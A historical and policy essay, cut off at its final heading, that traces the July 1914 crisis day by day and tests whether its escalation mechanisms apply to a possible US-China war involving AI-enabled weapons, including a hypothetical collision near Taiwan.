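# Where the July 1914 analogy breaks down for crises among AI-empowered powers

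## How the July 1914 crisis became a general war

The July Crisis was the five weeks between 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb gunman killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. It began as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and its small neighbour Serbia. By the end, five of Europe's six great powers were in the war, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and Russia, France and Britain on the other. Only Italy stayed out. The historian Francis Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017) that many concepts in international relations, including pre-emptive war and inadvertent escalation, draw on what scholars believe happened in those weeks.

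People who fear a war between AI-empowered powers now draw the comparison with July 1914. An AI-empowered power is a state whose military, intelligence and economic strength depends heavily on advanced AI, which today means chiefly the United States and China. For the analogy to be useful, the conditions that pushed leaders from one step to the next in 1914 must hold again and push in the same direction, though the state itself need not resemble the German Empire. Gavin tests a related analogy, between Europe's railways and modern cyber capabilities. The two are fairly similar in speed, since both shorten the time for decisions, but they differ in visibility. Anyone could see a railway and count its rolling stock, and it was clear who had sent a troop train, whereas cyber capabilities are hard to measure and cyber attacks are hard to trace. An analogy can therefore hold for one mechanism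 and fail for another, so testing it requires understanding the mechanisms first.

### Twenty-five slow days

On 28 June Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the capital of Austrian-ruled Bosnia. According to the historian Annika Mombauer's encyclopedia article *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-Online, 2018), a secret society called the Black Hand was behind the plot. Its members included Serbia's head of military intelligence, but the Serbian government had not approved the murder.

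The chief of the Austro-Hungarian general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded mobilisation against Serbia the next day. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know what Germany would do. An Austrian envoy went to Berlin, and on 5–6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to back whatever Austria-Hungary decided to do about Serbia. Historians call this the "blank cheque". *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015) identifies three German assumptions behind it: that Austria would strike at once and present Europe with a fait accompli, that Russia was not ready for a general war, and that the Tsar would not stand up for a state accused of sheltering the killers of a fellow royal.

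Austria's ministers agreed on 7 July to provoke a war by making demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. They delayed because many soldiers were on harvest leave, and because the French president was due in St Petersburg from 20 to 23 July and Vienna did not want the French and Russian leaders together when the news arrived. The note to Serbia was essentially ready on 12 July, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years, but Vienna held it for another eleven days. *The month that changed the world*, Gordon Martel's day-by-day account (2014), describes how Vienna and Berlin kept up a show of calm in the meantime. Conrad left for his annual holiday, and the Kaiser stayed on his Baltic cruise. On Sunday 19 July, the Austro-Hungarian ministers arrived at Berchtold's house in unmarked cars and settled the final text.

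So it was mainly a few people in Vienna and Berlin who used the slow phase. Elsewhere, few expected an international crisis. Attention in London was on Ireland, and in Paris on a murder trial. Russia, France and Britain could have spent those weeks on diplomacy if they had known a crisis was coming.

### The last twelve days

At 6 p.m. on 23 July the Austrian minister in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum, which gave Serbia forty-eight hours to accept. Serbia agreed to nearly everything but refused to let Austrian officials investigate on its soil. The minister had orders to break off relations whatever the answer, and did so on 25 July. Russia began a "period preparatory to war" early the next day. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference of ambassadors, but Germany declined to take part. By the morning of 27 July, as Martel points out, more than thirty-six hours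 had passed since the deadline and little had happened as a result.

The crisis sped up on 28 July. That morning the Kaiser read the Serbian reply and concluded that it removed every cause for war. He suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade as security and negotiate the rest. Just before noon Berchtold, worried that Austria was about to lose German support, got the Austrian emperor's consent to declare war on Serbia and sent the declaration by telegram. Austrian guns shelled Belgrade that night.

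Russia now had to decide how far to mobilise, that is, to call up its reservists and move them by rail to the frontier. A partial mobilisation, covering four military districts, would threaten only Austria-Hungary, while a general one would also threaten Germany. On 28 July Tsar Nicholas II authorised the partial version, which his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped would reassure Berlin. In Martel's account, the generals objected that a partial call-up would end in chaos and leave Russia vulnerable if Germany attacked. By 9 p.m. on 29 July an order for general mobilisation was ready, but minutes before it was sent the Tsar stopped it by messenger and reinstated the partial one. On the afternoon of 30 July Sazonov told the Tsar that war was almost inevitable. The Tsar gave way, and the decree for general mobilisation followed at 5 p.m.

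The remaining steps took five days. The clock times for 1 August come from *On This Day*, which reprints a London chronology of the war.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation. Germany proclaims an imminent danger of war. At midnight its ambassador gives Russia twelve hours to stop all war measures; France has eighteen hours to say whether it will stay neutral. |
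| 1 August | Russia's deadline passes at noon without a reply. France orders mobilisation at 3.40 p.m. and Germany at 5 p.m. Germany declares war on Russia at 7.10 p.m. |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg. Germany gives Belgium twelve hours to let its army through. |
| 3 August | Belgium refuses at 7 a.m. Germany declares war on France at 6 p.m. |
| 4 August | German troops enter Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

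### Six mechanisms of escalation

Six pressures recur in accounts of the crisis. Historians dispute how much these pressures explain compared with the deliberate choices made in Vienna and Berlin, but each was at work at some identifiable moment.

With railways, an army that began to mobilise early could have more men at the frontier sooner, and the German war plan depended on that lead. *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (Neiberg, 2018) explains that the plan sent seven of Germany's eight field armies against France, whatever crisis had started the war. They had to win there before Russia, larger but slower, was ready in the east. This created *first-mover pressure*, the incentive to act before a rival does because whoever acts first gains a military advantage. *A Popular History of The Great War* summarises a telegram in which the British ambassador in Berlin passed on the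 German reasoning that Germany "had the speed and Russia had the numbers", so Germany could not let Russia bring those numbers up.

France faced the same pressure. On 1 August General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, threatened to resign unless the cabinet ordered mobilisation, and warned that France was already two days behind Germany. A divided cabinet agreed. It also kept a rule barring soldiers from going within ten kilometres of the German border, on pain of court martial, largely so that Britain would see France as the victim of any attack. Martel notes that Joffre had disliked such limits from the start because they hampered his planned offensive. The pressure to move first was strong in 1914, but a government could still accept a military disadvantage for a political reason.

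Railways also gave German planners a longer-term worry. Russia planned to enlarge its army and improve its lines, and they expected their head start to vanish within a few years. This gave them a *preventive motive*, the wish to fight now because one expects to be weaker later. Martel relates that by 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, was arguing for immediate action because Russia was not yet ready for war but before long would "crush us by the number of her soldiers". Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, finds the same argument among the generals, some of whom wanted war for its own sake. By Mulligan's account, the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not in early July think a European war probable, but held that if one had to come, 1914 was better than several years later.

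The motive for preventive war depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, told Berlin that Germany faced no imminent danger from Russia and was risking everything for "mere adventure". This led the chancellor to lose confidence in him.

How a Balkan quarrel could reach France is plainest in a document from 29 July. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to the chancellor from the chief of the German general staff, traced the steps in advance:

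1. Austria-Hungary marches into Serbia with eight army corps and finds Russia preparing twelve.
2. It must then mobilise the other half of its army, which makes a clash with Russia inevitable.
3. That clash obliges Germany, as Austria's ally, to mobilise.
4. Russia mobilises its remaining districts and says that Germany is attacking it.
5. France, bound by treaty to help Russia against a German attack, comes in.

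This is *alliance entanglement*, the spread of a local quarrel through promises to defend allies. Moltke got the sequence broadly right, but he was also arguing for German military measures and wanted Russia to be blamed, so his claim that the sequence was "inevitable" deserves some suspicion. The treaties made some choices much more likely, but not inevitable. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral. Britain fought even though it was not part of the Franco-Russian alliance and, as Grey told Parliament, did not even know its terms.

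Berlin's most damaging error was also about British policy. German leaders believed that Britain might well stay out of the war, a case of *misread intentions*, or false beliefs about what a rival wants or will do. On the evening of 29 July, Bethmann Hollweg told the British ambassador that Germany would take no French territory in Europe if Britain remained neutral, but he would not promise the same for France's colonies. Grey flatly rejected the offer the next day.

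Berlin was overconfident about a decision that London had not yet taken. On the day of the offer, the British cabinet had, in Martel's phrase, "decided not to decide", and Grey had told the French ambassador not to count on British help. According to 1914-1918-Online, Grey kept silent because his cabinet was divided and because he feared that a firm promise would make France and Russia readier to risk war. Lichnowsky's warnings about British opinion suggest that German intelligence was partly at fault, but no spy could have reported a decision that did not exist. Whether an earlier British declaration would have held Germany back is unknown.

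The German hope of British neutrality led to a final exchange between the Kaiser and Moltke that is the standard illustration of *plan rigidity*, the inability of leaders to alter or halt military plans once they have begun. Moltke wrote it down that November, and The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923), a review of his published papers, retells it. Late in the afternoon of 1 August, the delighted Kaiser sent for Moltke and told him that Britain had offered to guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France, so the whole army could march east. Moltke said that this was impossible because the timetable for a million men had taken years of work, and turning them round would deliver to the east "a mere mass of armed men, without organization and without commissariat". The Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, the victor of earlier wars, would have given a different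 reply.

The Kaiser still overruled Moltke. Berlin ordered its troops to respect the neutrality of Luxembourg, which a German division was to occupy the next day, and told Grey that they would not cross the French frontier before the evening of 3 August. Moltke went back to his room, wept by his own account, and refused to sign anything. At about 11 p.m. the Kaiser summoned him again. A telegram from King George V had shown that Britain had made no offer. Lichnowsky had mistaken a hypothetical question from Grey for a firm proposal. The Kaiser told Moltke, "Now you can do what you like!" and the advance went ahead.

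Moltke had just lost his command when he wrote this, and the reviewer found one probable slip of memory, so the dialogue may not be exact. But the constraint he described was real. 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) reports that in 1913 Moltke himself cancelled the plan for a main deployment in the east, which left Germany unable to fight Russia without also fighting France. By Moltke's own account, the Kaiser did stop part of the deployment for some hours, although the episode is usually told as proof that nobody could. The Kaiser could not redirect it east because the staff no longer had a plan for that.

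Finally, *time compression* leaves leaders less time to learn, consult, decide and reply. Germany's demand on Russia is the clearest case. The German ambassador delivered it at midnight on 31 July, with a deadline of noon the next day. The German Foreign Office's *German White-Book* (1914) documents that telegrams between the two monarchs had already crossed on the afternoon of 31 July. The Tsar promised that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued, and the Kaiser told him that peace depended on Russia halting its preparations. Two hours after the deadline, the Tsar wired again to say he understood that Germany had to mobilise, but he asked for a guarantee that this did not mean war.

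For Germany it did. Its government had warned Russia days earlier that "mobilization means war", and a plan that required a quick victory in France left little room for an army to mobilise and wait. (The White Book is wartime advocacy, with a subtitle accusing Russia of betrayal, and it dates the Russian general mobilisation a day late. The telegrams are still useful.)

Governments, not technology, set these deadlines: forty-eight hours for Serbia, twelve for Russia, eighteen for France, twelve for Belgium. Neiberg observes that earlier crises in Morocco and Sudan had taken months of diplomacy to defuse, and that the forty-eight-hour limit left no time for it. Vienna chose the hour for delivering its ultimatum to Serbia so that the French president would be at sea, and he did not return to France until 29 July. Slow telegrams and telegrams that crossed in transit made things worse, but much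 of the time pressure was a deliberate tactic.

### Pre-emptive war, preventive war and inadvertent escalation

Discussions of 1914 often run together three different ways into a war.

A *pre-emptive* war is one a country starts because it believes an enemy is about to attack. Germany justified its war on Russia this way, saying that Russian troops were massing and that the empire could not safely wait, though the example is imperfect. Russia had said it could stay mobilised for months without fighting, and the Tsar had promised that his troops would not provoke anyone. After a week of Russian denials about call-ups, German leaders had reason to doubt such assurances, but much of their fear was of losing their head start, whether or not a Russian attack was days away.

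A state starts a *preventive* war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it and prefers to fight before that happens, even though no attack on it is imminent. Berchtold made this argument to his fellow ministers on 7 July, nearly three weeks before Russia took its first military measures. He said that Russian policy made a conflict unavoidable in the long run, and that Austria-Hungary should get ahead of its enemies by "a timely reckoning with Serbia" while it still could.

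*Inadvertent escalation* is a step towards war that the side taking it did not expect the other side to treat as one. The Tsar took such a step in a telegram that the Kaiser read on the morning of 30 July. Nicholas meant to reassure Wilhelm by explaining that Russia's military measures were purely a defence against Austria and that his government had decided on them five days before. Wilhelm fixed on the five days and refused to keep mediating, because his cousin had asked him to mediate and had "secretly mobilized behind my back". Martel records that Wilhelm was again urging Vienna to halt at Belgrade that same evening, so the telegram did not cause the war. But it delayed his mediation by most of a day, and by 5 p.m. Russia had ordered general mobilisation.

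These differences affect which measures might prevent a war. Pulling troops back from a border may calm a government that expects an attack tomorrow, and a quick, candid conversation might have repaired the damage of the Tsar's telegram. Neither would have done much to reassure Berchtold or Jagow, who were worried about how powerful Russia would be in a few years.

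## The case for 1914 as a warning to AI powers

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, gave the best-known version of this view in April 2023. In The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), he said the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War One situation". Neither side had much room for political concessions, so any disturbance could end in catastrophe. He thought technology made this worse because weapons could now recognise their own targets. Military doctrine called for a human in the chain of decision, but he doubted that this would always be possible in practice. He said governments that used such weapons systematically would lose control of them "much quicker than in World War One".

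Kissinger thought the parallel was incomplete. He said that two powers of this type would historically have been bound to fight, but that nuclear weapons and AI made this "not a normal circumstance". In his argument, AI could make a war harder to control, but also so destructive that responsible leaders would try to avoid one.

Odd Arne Westad, a historian at Yale, makes the fullest case for the analogy in his book *The Coming Storm* (2026). In the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), he says he wrote it out of "sheer irritation" with comparisons between the present and the Cold War. The Cold War had two superpowers with opposed ideologies and separate economic systems. Today several great powers compete within one capitalist economy, as they did before 1914. Westad compares the United States to Britain, a leading power that has tired of the global system it built, and China to imperial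 Germany, which became the strongest state in its region within a generation. He compares Russia to Austria-Hungary, the declining neighbour whose quarrels can pull a stronger friend into war.

In *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, a November 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Westad also rejected 1939 as a model. The hatreds of the 1930s grew out of a ruinous war and a global depression, and the world has not recently been through either. He calls the book a warning and not a prophecy, but in *The Coming Storm*, an interview published by keenon, he judged a great-power war "more likely than not" if things continue as they are.

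Others speak of sleepwalking, an image from the historian Christopher Clark's book *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, titled a 2020 essay on American and Chinese tensions "Beware the Guns of August—in Asia", after Barbara Tuchman's history of 1914. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, who elsewhere argued that nuclear weapons make leaders more prudent, warned of a "sleepwalker syndrome" in a 2021 column for Project Syndicate. In the column, which does not mention AI, he traced the inflexibility of 1914 to growing nationalism, complacency after forty years without a great-power war in Europe, and a German policy that was ambitious but vague. He saw new versions of these conditions in Chinese assertiveness and American populism.

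### Four premises

Taken together, these warnings rest on four premises:

1. Power is shifting, and some leaders think time is against them.
2. Leaders do not understand what their new technology would do in a war.
3. Small disputes connect to large ones.
4. Decisions come faster than leaders can deliberate.

If all of them hold, a minor incident could grow into a general war that few people set out to fight.

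In *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Westad gives figures for the shift in power. China produced about 4 per cent of world output in 1990 and produces 19 per cent now, against about 15 per cent for the United States. These shares make sense only if adjusted for price differences between countries, since the American economy is still larger at market exchange rates. China also has 28 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity, nearly twice Germany's share in 1913.

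A state that expects to keep rising can wait, so the danger comes when its leaders think the rise is ending. Chinese growth fell from over 10 per cent in 2010 to perhaps 2 or 3 per cent in 2024, and by 2050 the country's population will have shrunk by at least 200 million. Westad reports talk in Beijing that China is now at the peak of its relative influence, and worries there about India's growth that remind him of German worries about Russia. This preventive motive does not depend on AI, though fear of permanently losing the AI race could strengthen it and might even tempt a state to attack a rival's AI projects. The evidence is thinner than for 1914, when Jagow and others put the argument in writing, because Westad is relaying conversations and concedes that not all Chinese decision-makers think this way.

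The claim that leaders do not understand their technology depends much more on AI. Kissinger recalled that the people who started the First World War expected it to last six months. After a week of closed discussions among officials and executives, Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of national security, was convinced that nobody knew how likely the gravest AI risks were or what to do about them. He had in mind engineered pandemics and machines that might threaten human survival. Yet the American security community was almost unanimous that the United States must stay ahead in AI, Allison reports in *The National Insecurity of AI*. How AI would perform in a naval battle is a different question, and the claim that leaders do not understand this rests mostly on the fact that no two great powers have fought each other using AI.

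Ignorance of this kind can reach the top of a government. Kissinger described an arms-control meeting to which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, brought his minister of production. When Kissinger began to discuss what the weapons could do, the minister threw such a fit that his colleagues removed him. Kissinger's team later wondered whether the Soviet foreign minister had known what his own side's weapons could do. Kissinger valued arms talks partly because each side learned what the other had and how it thought. He wanted the United States and China to begin similar exchanges about new technology, in "baby steps".

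Small disputes would connect to large ones even without AI. In his book, Westad calls Taiwan "Alsace, Bosnia, and Belgium rolled into one", a line quoted in Elizabeth Samet's review, *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (Kritik Bakış, 2026). Alsace was territory that France wanted back, Bosnia was where nationalists set off the crisis, and the invasion of Belgium brought in Britain. In an extract on Literary Hub, Westad adds that officials in Washington and Beijing treat everything the other country does, from naval policy to trade, as proof of aggression, and that almost nobody tries to separate the issues. A run of contained crises can hide the danger. According to Westad, the Kaiser was furious when his staff called him back from his sailing holiday in July 1914, because there had already been thirteen Balkan crises in his reign and none had spread beyond the Balkans.

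As for speed, Westad expects AI-driven analysis and targeting, along with autonomous weapons, to put severe pressure on political leaders and military command. James Lindsay, who conducted the November interview, goes further, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* that AI increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach. Writers on military AI such as Paul Scharre call the extreme case a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems escalate against each other before people can step in. But AI would add to an existing problem, since missiles, instant video and constant news would hurry leaders even without it, as deliberate deadlines did in 1914.

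Without AI, the argument is roughly the one Nye made in 2021, which is still serious. AI adds a weapon whose effects nobody has seen in a great-power war, and it leaves less time to learn what they are.

### A collision near Taiwan

Nye writes in his column that American policy tries to deter both a Taiwanese declaration of independence and a Chinese attack. Even if China only blockaded Taiwan or seized an outlying island, he writes, "all bets would be off" if ships or aircraft collided and people died. The United States might then freeze Chinese assets, and the crisis could turn into a war.

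Suppose China announces that its coastguard will inspect every ship bound for Taiwan. On the third night, an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat rams an American destroyer escorting a tanker, and eleven sailors die. Beijing says its operators had lost contact with the boat. Washington cannot tell whether this is true.

The trouble would have begun earlier, with *misread intentions*. Beijing regards the inspections as police work and expects the Americans to protest but stay away. Washington has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, so Chinese intelligence faces the same difficulty that German intelligence faced with Britain.

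The crisis then spreads through *alliance entanglement*. American aircraft fly from bases in Japan, and China warns Tokyo that it will treat any country that lends its airfields as a party to the conflict. In Washington, officials argue that if the United States abandons Taiwan, no ally will trust it again. Kissinger made the same point in 2023, saying that America could not simply drop Taiwan without weakening its position elsewhere.

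Both sides know that aircraft are easiest to destroy on the ground, so each feels pressure to strike first. An American commander might scatter his planes across smaller airfields to protect them, and Chinese software that analyses satellite images could rate this as probable preparation for a strike. The Tsar's partial mobilisation in July 1914 was misread in much the same way.

The people in Beijing who think China is at its peak can now argue that if a fight over Taiwan has to come, it had better come this year, before the workforce shrinks further and Japan finishes rearming. Their argument expresses the *preventive motive* in almost the same words Jagow used.

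The American president asks for a limited operation that would break the blockade without touching the Chinese mainland. The staff reply that their plan opens with strikes on coastal radars and missile sites, and that the later stages depend on those strikes. The 1914 analogy predicts this *plan rigidity*, which may take a new form. Both navies may have given their defensive systems standing permission to fire on any uncrewed craft that comes within a set distance. This is pre-delegation, authority that leaders grant in advance for use under set conditions. It stays in force while the diplomats talk unless someone remembers to withdraw it.

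Meanwhile, footage of the burning destroyer has spread worldwide within an hour, and China has given foreign warships until morning to leave. This *time compression* means the president must respond before anyone has established why the boat turned.

Each step in the scenario is plausible but not certain, and like all such stories, it leaves out the moments when people might stop. War plans are secret, so outsiders can't know whether a president would have only one to choose from. A real collision also ended without war. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, and the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. China was much weaker then and nobody was blockading Taiwan, so a collision today might not end as well, but Hainan shows that a death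 at a bad moment need not start the sequence.

### Ending small conflicts early

Westad's main lesson from 1914, in Lindsay's summary, is that governments must end small conflicts before they grow into far larger ones. He wants ceasefires in Ukraine and Iran, and at least a temporary compromise over Taiwan. He outlines such a compromise in *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'* (Feinberg, Westad and Patja, 2026), a podcast from April. The United States would declare that it will under no circumstances support Taiwanese independence. In return, China would say that it regards the use of force as unthinkable unless Taiwan declares formal independence. He says Chinese legislation currently blurs the line between formal independence and the separate government that Taiwan already has.

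Michael Feinberg, a former FBI official who hosted the discussion, objected that this only postpones the problem. He said the great powers' arrangements after 1815 had also postponed conflict but did not prevent the revolutions of 1848 or the wars of German unification. Westad replied that postponement is the aim because it gives other things time to change. He said the arrangements were good enough to avoid a cataclysmic war for almost a century.

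Diplomats settled the crises over Morocco and the Balkans by compromise, and the Balkan Wars were over by the summer of 1913. But by Nye's account, those compromises left behind frustration and a growing appetite for a short, decisive war. If he is right, ending a small conflict is not enough, because a settlement that humiliates one side can make the next crisis worse. This matters for Taiwan, where any compromise would have to survive being unpopular in Beijing, Washington and Taipei.

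Peter Slezkine, who interviewed Westad for the Stimson Center, doubted that today's wars are merging. Russia and China had not joined the war in Iran, China had stayed out of the fighting between India and Pakistan, and the war in Ukraine had remained remarkably confined. Westad answered that people also saw the Boer War and the Balkan Wars as regional, until they helped create the climate for a world war. That is fair as history, but it makes his argument hard to test if wars that spread and wars that stay regional both count as signs of a coming world war.

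Kritik Bakış's *Are We Back to 1914?* (2026), the harshest review, calls the analogy "muddled" and criticises Westad for repeatedly undercutting it. Westad concedes, for example, that NATO and the American alliances with Japan and South Korea are far more established than the Triple Entente, the loose grouping of Britain, France and Russia. This difference matters because firm promises leave a rival less room to make the mistake Germany made about Britain. It helps least over Taiwan, where the danger is greatest, because the United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan. The Spectator Australia's *Learning from history requires sophistication and skill* (2026) adds that China, unlike Germany, does not sit in the middle of a continent among its rivals.

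Some of Westad's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He cites polls in which two in five Americans expect a war with China within five years, and says that suspicion between peoples is much higher than before 1914. Nobody polled the public in 1914, so that comparison has no firm baseline. Samet also notices a tension between Westad's claims that many people expect a great-power war and that most consider one highly unlikely. She finds the first more convincing.

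Even a loose analogy can be useful to decision-makers. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy, who had recently read Tuchman's book, cited 1914 as an example of how not to make decisions while his generals pressed for strikes on Cuba. The Spectator Australia reviewer regards this as the right way to use history, because Kennedy drew on one pattern of behaviour, leaders hurried along by military timetables, which was relevant whether or not Khrushchev resembled the Kaiser.

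### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the 1914 warning would be more incidents like Hainan that end in negotiation, especially if they kill people on both sides and involve automated weapons. If China's growth keeps slowing and its population keeps falling, but its leaders still do not press harder on Taiwan, then the "now or never" thinking that Westad reports has little influence on policy. The warning would also be weaker if commanders in exercises or smaller wars could reliably halt their automated systems on order, or if better analysis from AI gave leaders more time to decide.

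*The Coming Storm*, another review, published in The Key Reporter, offers a further test of the analogy. If the analogy holds, rival powers should intervene abroad more often as each seeks an advantage over the others. A general retreat by the great powers from foreign conflicts would count against it. Westad's book announced that the era of American global intervention was over shortly before the United States went to war with Iran, a war that fits his analogy better than his forecast.

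The view's account of 1914 is also open to challenge. Lindsay writes of countries moving towards a war that no one wants, and the image of sleepwalking implies the same. But Westad himself writes that Austria's leaders clearly wanted a war with Serbia, even if it was less clear what they wanted it for. If leaders in Vienna and Berlin understood the risk of a wider war and accepted it, then better communication and slower machines would not have been enough to prevent war in 1914, and they might not be enough in a crisis over Taiwan.

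## The case that 1914 was a choice and not an accident

Many historians think the leaders of 1914 understood the risk. Holger Afflerbach argues that the great powers entered the war by choice, according to *Was WWI inevitable?*, the Washington Examiner's review of his book. If he is right, the popular analogy starts from a false premise, because people who use it treat 1914 as an accident that railways and timetables made likely, and then ask whether AI could cause another.

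### What leaders thought mobilisation meant

In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about who was responsible for the war, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Europe's leaders realised where mobilisation would lead when they ordered it. He therefore doubts Tuchman's claim that they tried to back away from war but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". The schedules could have trapped leaders only if they had ordered mobilisation without realising where it would lead.

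His best evidence comes from Germany. About a week before Russia's general mobilisation, Bethmann Hollweg said that if Russia mobilised there would be no time to talk, because Germany would have "to strike immediately in order to have any chance of winning". Grey, in London, also knew that Germany could not give up what he called "the advantage of time".

On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told Prussian ministers that Russia's mobilisation was not comparable to a western one and that Austria had forced Russia into it. Trachtenberg, who went back to the full text, points out that the chancellor must have meant Russia's partial mobilisation, because Germany did not learn of the general one until the next morning. Bethmann was also repeating, almost word for word, what Sazonov had told the German ambassador the day before, and he went on to dispute it. The document therefore does not support Fritz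 Fischer, whose books of the 1960s put the main blame for the war on Germany. Fischer read the remarks as an admission that talks could have continued after Russia's general mobilisation, and other historians repeated the claim.

The evidence about Russia is less direct. On 24 and 25 July its government decided on early measures to speed up a later mobilisation, and kept them secret. Trachtenberg takes the secrecy as a sign that ministers knew how Germany might react. On 30 July the French urged Russia to say it was slowing its preparations but to continue them. The general who ran Russia's mobilisation section later wrote that after 24 July the war "was already a decided thing". Trachtenberg thinks this may go too far, and the Tsar's last-minute cancellation of general mobilisation on 29 July hardly suggests that he thought war was already decided.

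Trachtenberg also questions the idea that military measures cut short a diplomatic process that was going well. German leaders had thought Russia was bluffing, but its partial mobilisation changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution, since Germany would not let Austria drag it into "a world conflagration". So it was the danger of war that had made him want to negotiate. Trachtenberg cites the economist Thomas Schelling's description of crises as a "competition in risk taking" and says that Russia had dramatically raised the stakes.

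Two critics in the same debate, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, think Trachtenberg assigns Berlin too little blame. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, whereas France and Russia mobilised because they believed war was only days away. But none of the three thinks the timetables took the politicians by surprise.

### Did leaders misjudge the war they were starting?

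Kissinger's remark that those who started the war expected it to last six months reflects an older account. Van Evera (1984) argued that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defenders stronger, but that Europeans increasingly believed attackers had the advantage and wars would be short.

Political scientists built general theories on this history. In a "security dilemma", one state frightens another by taking steps to protect itself. In the "spiral model", each side keeps reacting to the other's fear until they fight. According to theories of the "offence–defence balance", war is more likely when attacking is, or seems, easier than defending. Much of the worry about AI weapons that favour the attacker follows the same logic.

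In *The New History of World War I* (2007), the political scientist Keir Lieber argues that these theories do not fit the war that inspired them. In his view, German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". They wanted to dominate the continent and provoked a war to do so, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. They neither lost control of events nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first.

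There is good evidence that some German military leaders expected a long war. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed the original plan against France, thought a few weeks would be enough. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, his successor, Moltke, had doubts and eventually became convinced that the war would be long. Trachtenberg adds that in some studies the general staff judged the plan's basic goal, the encirclement and destruction of the French army, unachievable. In his memorandum on how the alliances would drag everyone in, Moltke also predicted a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe", yet he had been pressing for war. This weakens the hope that explaining the effects of AI weapons to leaders will be enough to restrain them.

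The claim that Germany set out to dominate Europe is harder to accept. A government planning a long war of conquest would have prepared for one, but Germany was spending about 3.5 per cent of its national income on the military and had made few economic preparations. Moltke also complained that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable" as other countries armed. That sounds like a fear of losing Germany's head start, which is close to the motive Lieber rules out.

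Lieber's view of German aims also resembles Fischer's, and Fischer's reputation has fallen. In 2007 the historian John Röhl claimed "something close to consensus" that the policies of Berlin and Vienna had caused the war, but by 2014 a reviewer of six new books called Fischer's thesis "almost dead". 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus on the subject as "fragile and short-lived", so the current one may not last either.

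### Railways, cyber and AI

Gavin questions how much the technology mattered. He compares railways with cyber capabilities and finds four main similarities (the first four rows below) and several differences. He does not discuss AI, but most of his points can be extended to it.

| Point | Railways in 1914 | Cyber capabilities | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in war | Delivered the soldiers who did the fighting | Work best alongside other forces and cannot occupy a country | Mostly carries over, though AI can also steer the weapon itself |
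| Civilian use | Transformed the economy before they transformed war | Hard to tell apart from civilian software | Carries over strongly, since one model can serve a business or an army |
| Globalisation | Tied countries together and exposed weaknesses | Same effect | Partly carries over, since chips and research cross borders but governments restrict both |
| Speed | Moved armies much faster | Move information almost instantly | Carries over |
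| Visibility | Rivals could count lines and trains | Hidden until someone uses them | Mixed: rivals can see data centres but not what a model can do |
| Flexibility | Fixed routes, hard to change once trains were moving | Can adapt during a battle | Software is easy to change, but the plans built around it may not be |
| Attribution | Obvious who sent a train | Attackers can hide | Like cyber for online attacks, less so for ships and aircraft |
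| Control | States commanded them | Small groups can use them | Mixed: private companies own the strongest models, and anyone can download weaker ones |

AI resembles railways in speed and civilian use, but much of it is as hard to observe as cyber capabilities. German intelligence learned of Russia's early military measures within days, because moving an army is hard to hide. In a crisis, a government that gives its AI systems wider permission to act might leave nothing for a rival to see. AI should be easier to redirect than a million men on trains, as long as someone has the authority to redirect it and remembers to use that authority.

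Gavin concludes that "railways did not cause World War I" and blames political conflicts: German and Russian ambitions, France's wish to recover its lost provinces, and Austria's fear of Serbian nationalism. Europe already had its railways during the earlier crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans, none of which became a general war. So railways were not enough to cause one, but they may have made one more likely. Germany cancelled its plan for an eastern deployment only in 1913, so its railway plans were more dangerous in 1914 than in the earlier crises.

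Gavin does give technology a smaller role. The hope of a short, decisive war made leaders readier to gamble, and by 1914 troops moved faster than governments could assess information. He is also struck by how few institutions Europe had for discussing a crisis, with nothing like the United Nations, NATO or a national security council. *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, which compares Germany in 1914 with China in 2014, similarly argues that international institutions now support the political groups that favour open economies, whereas such institutions were lacking in 1914.

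### Hotlines or settlements

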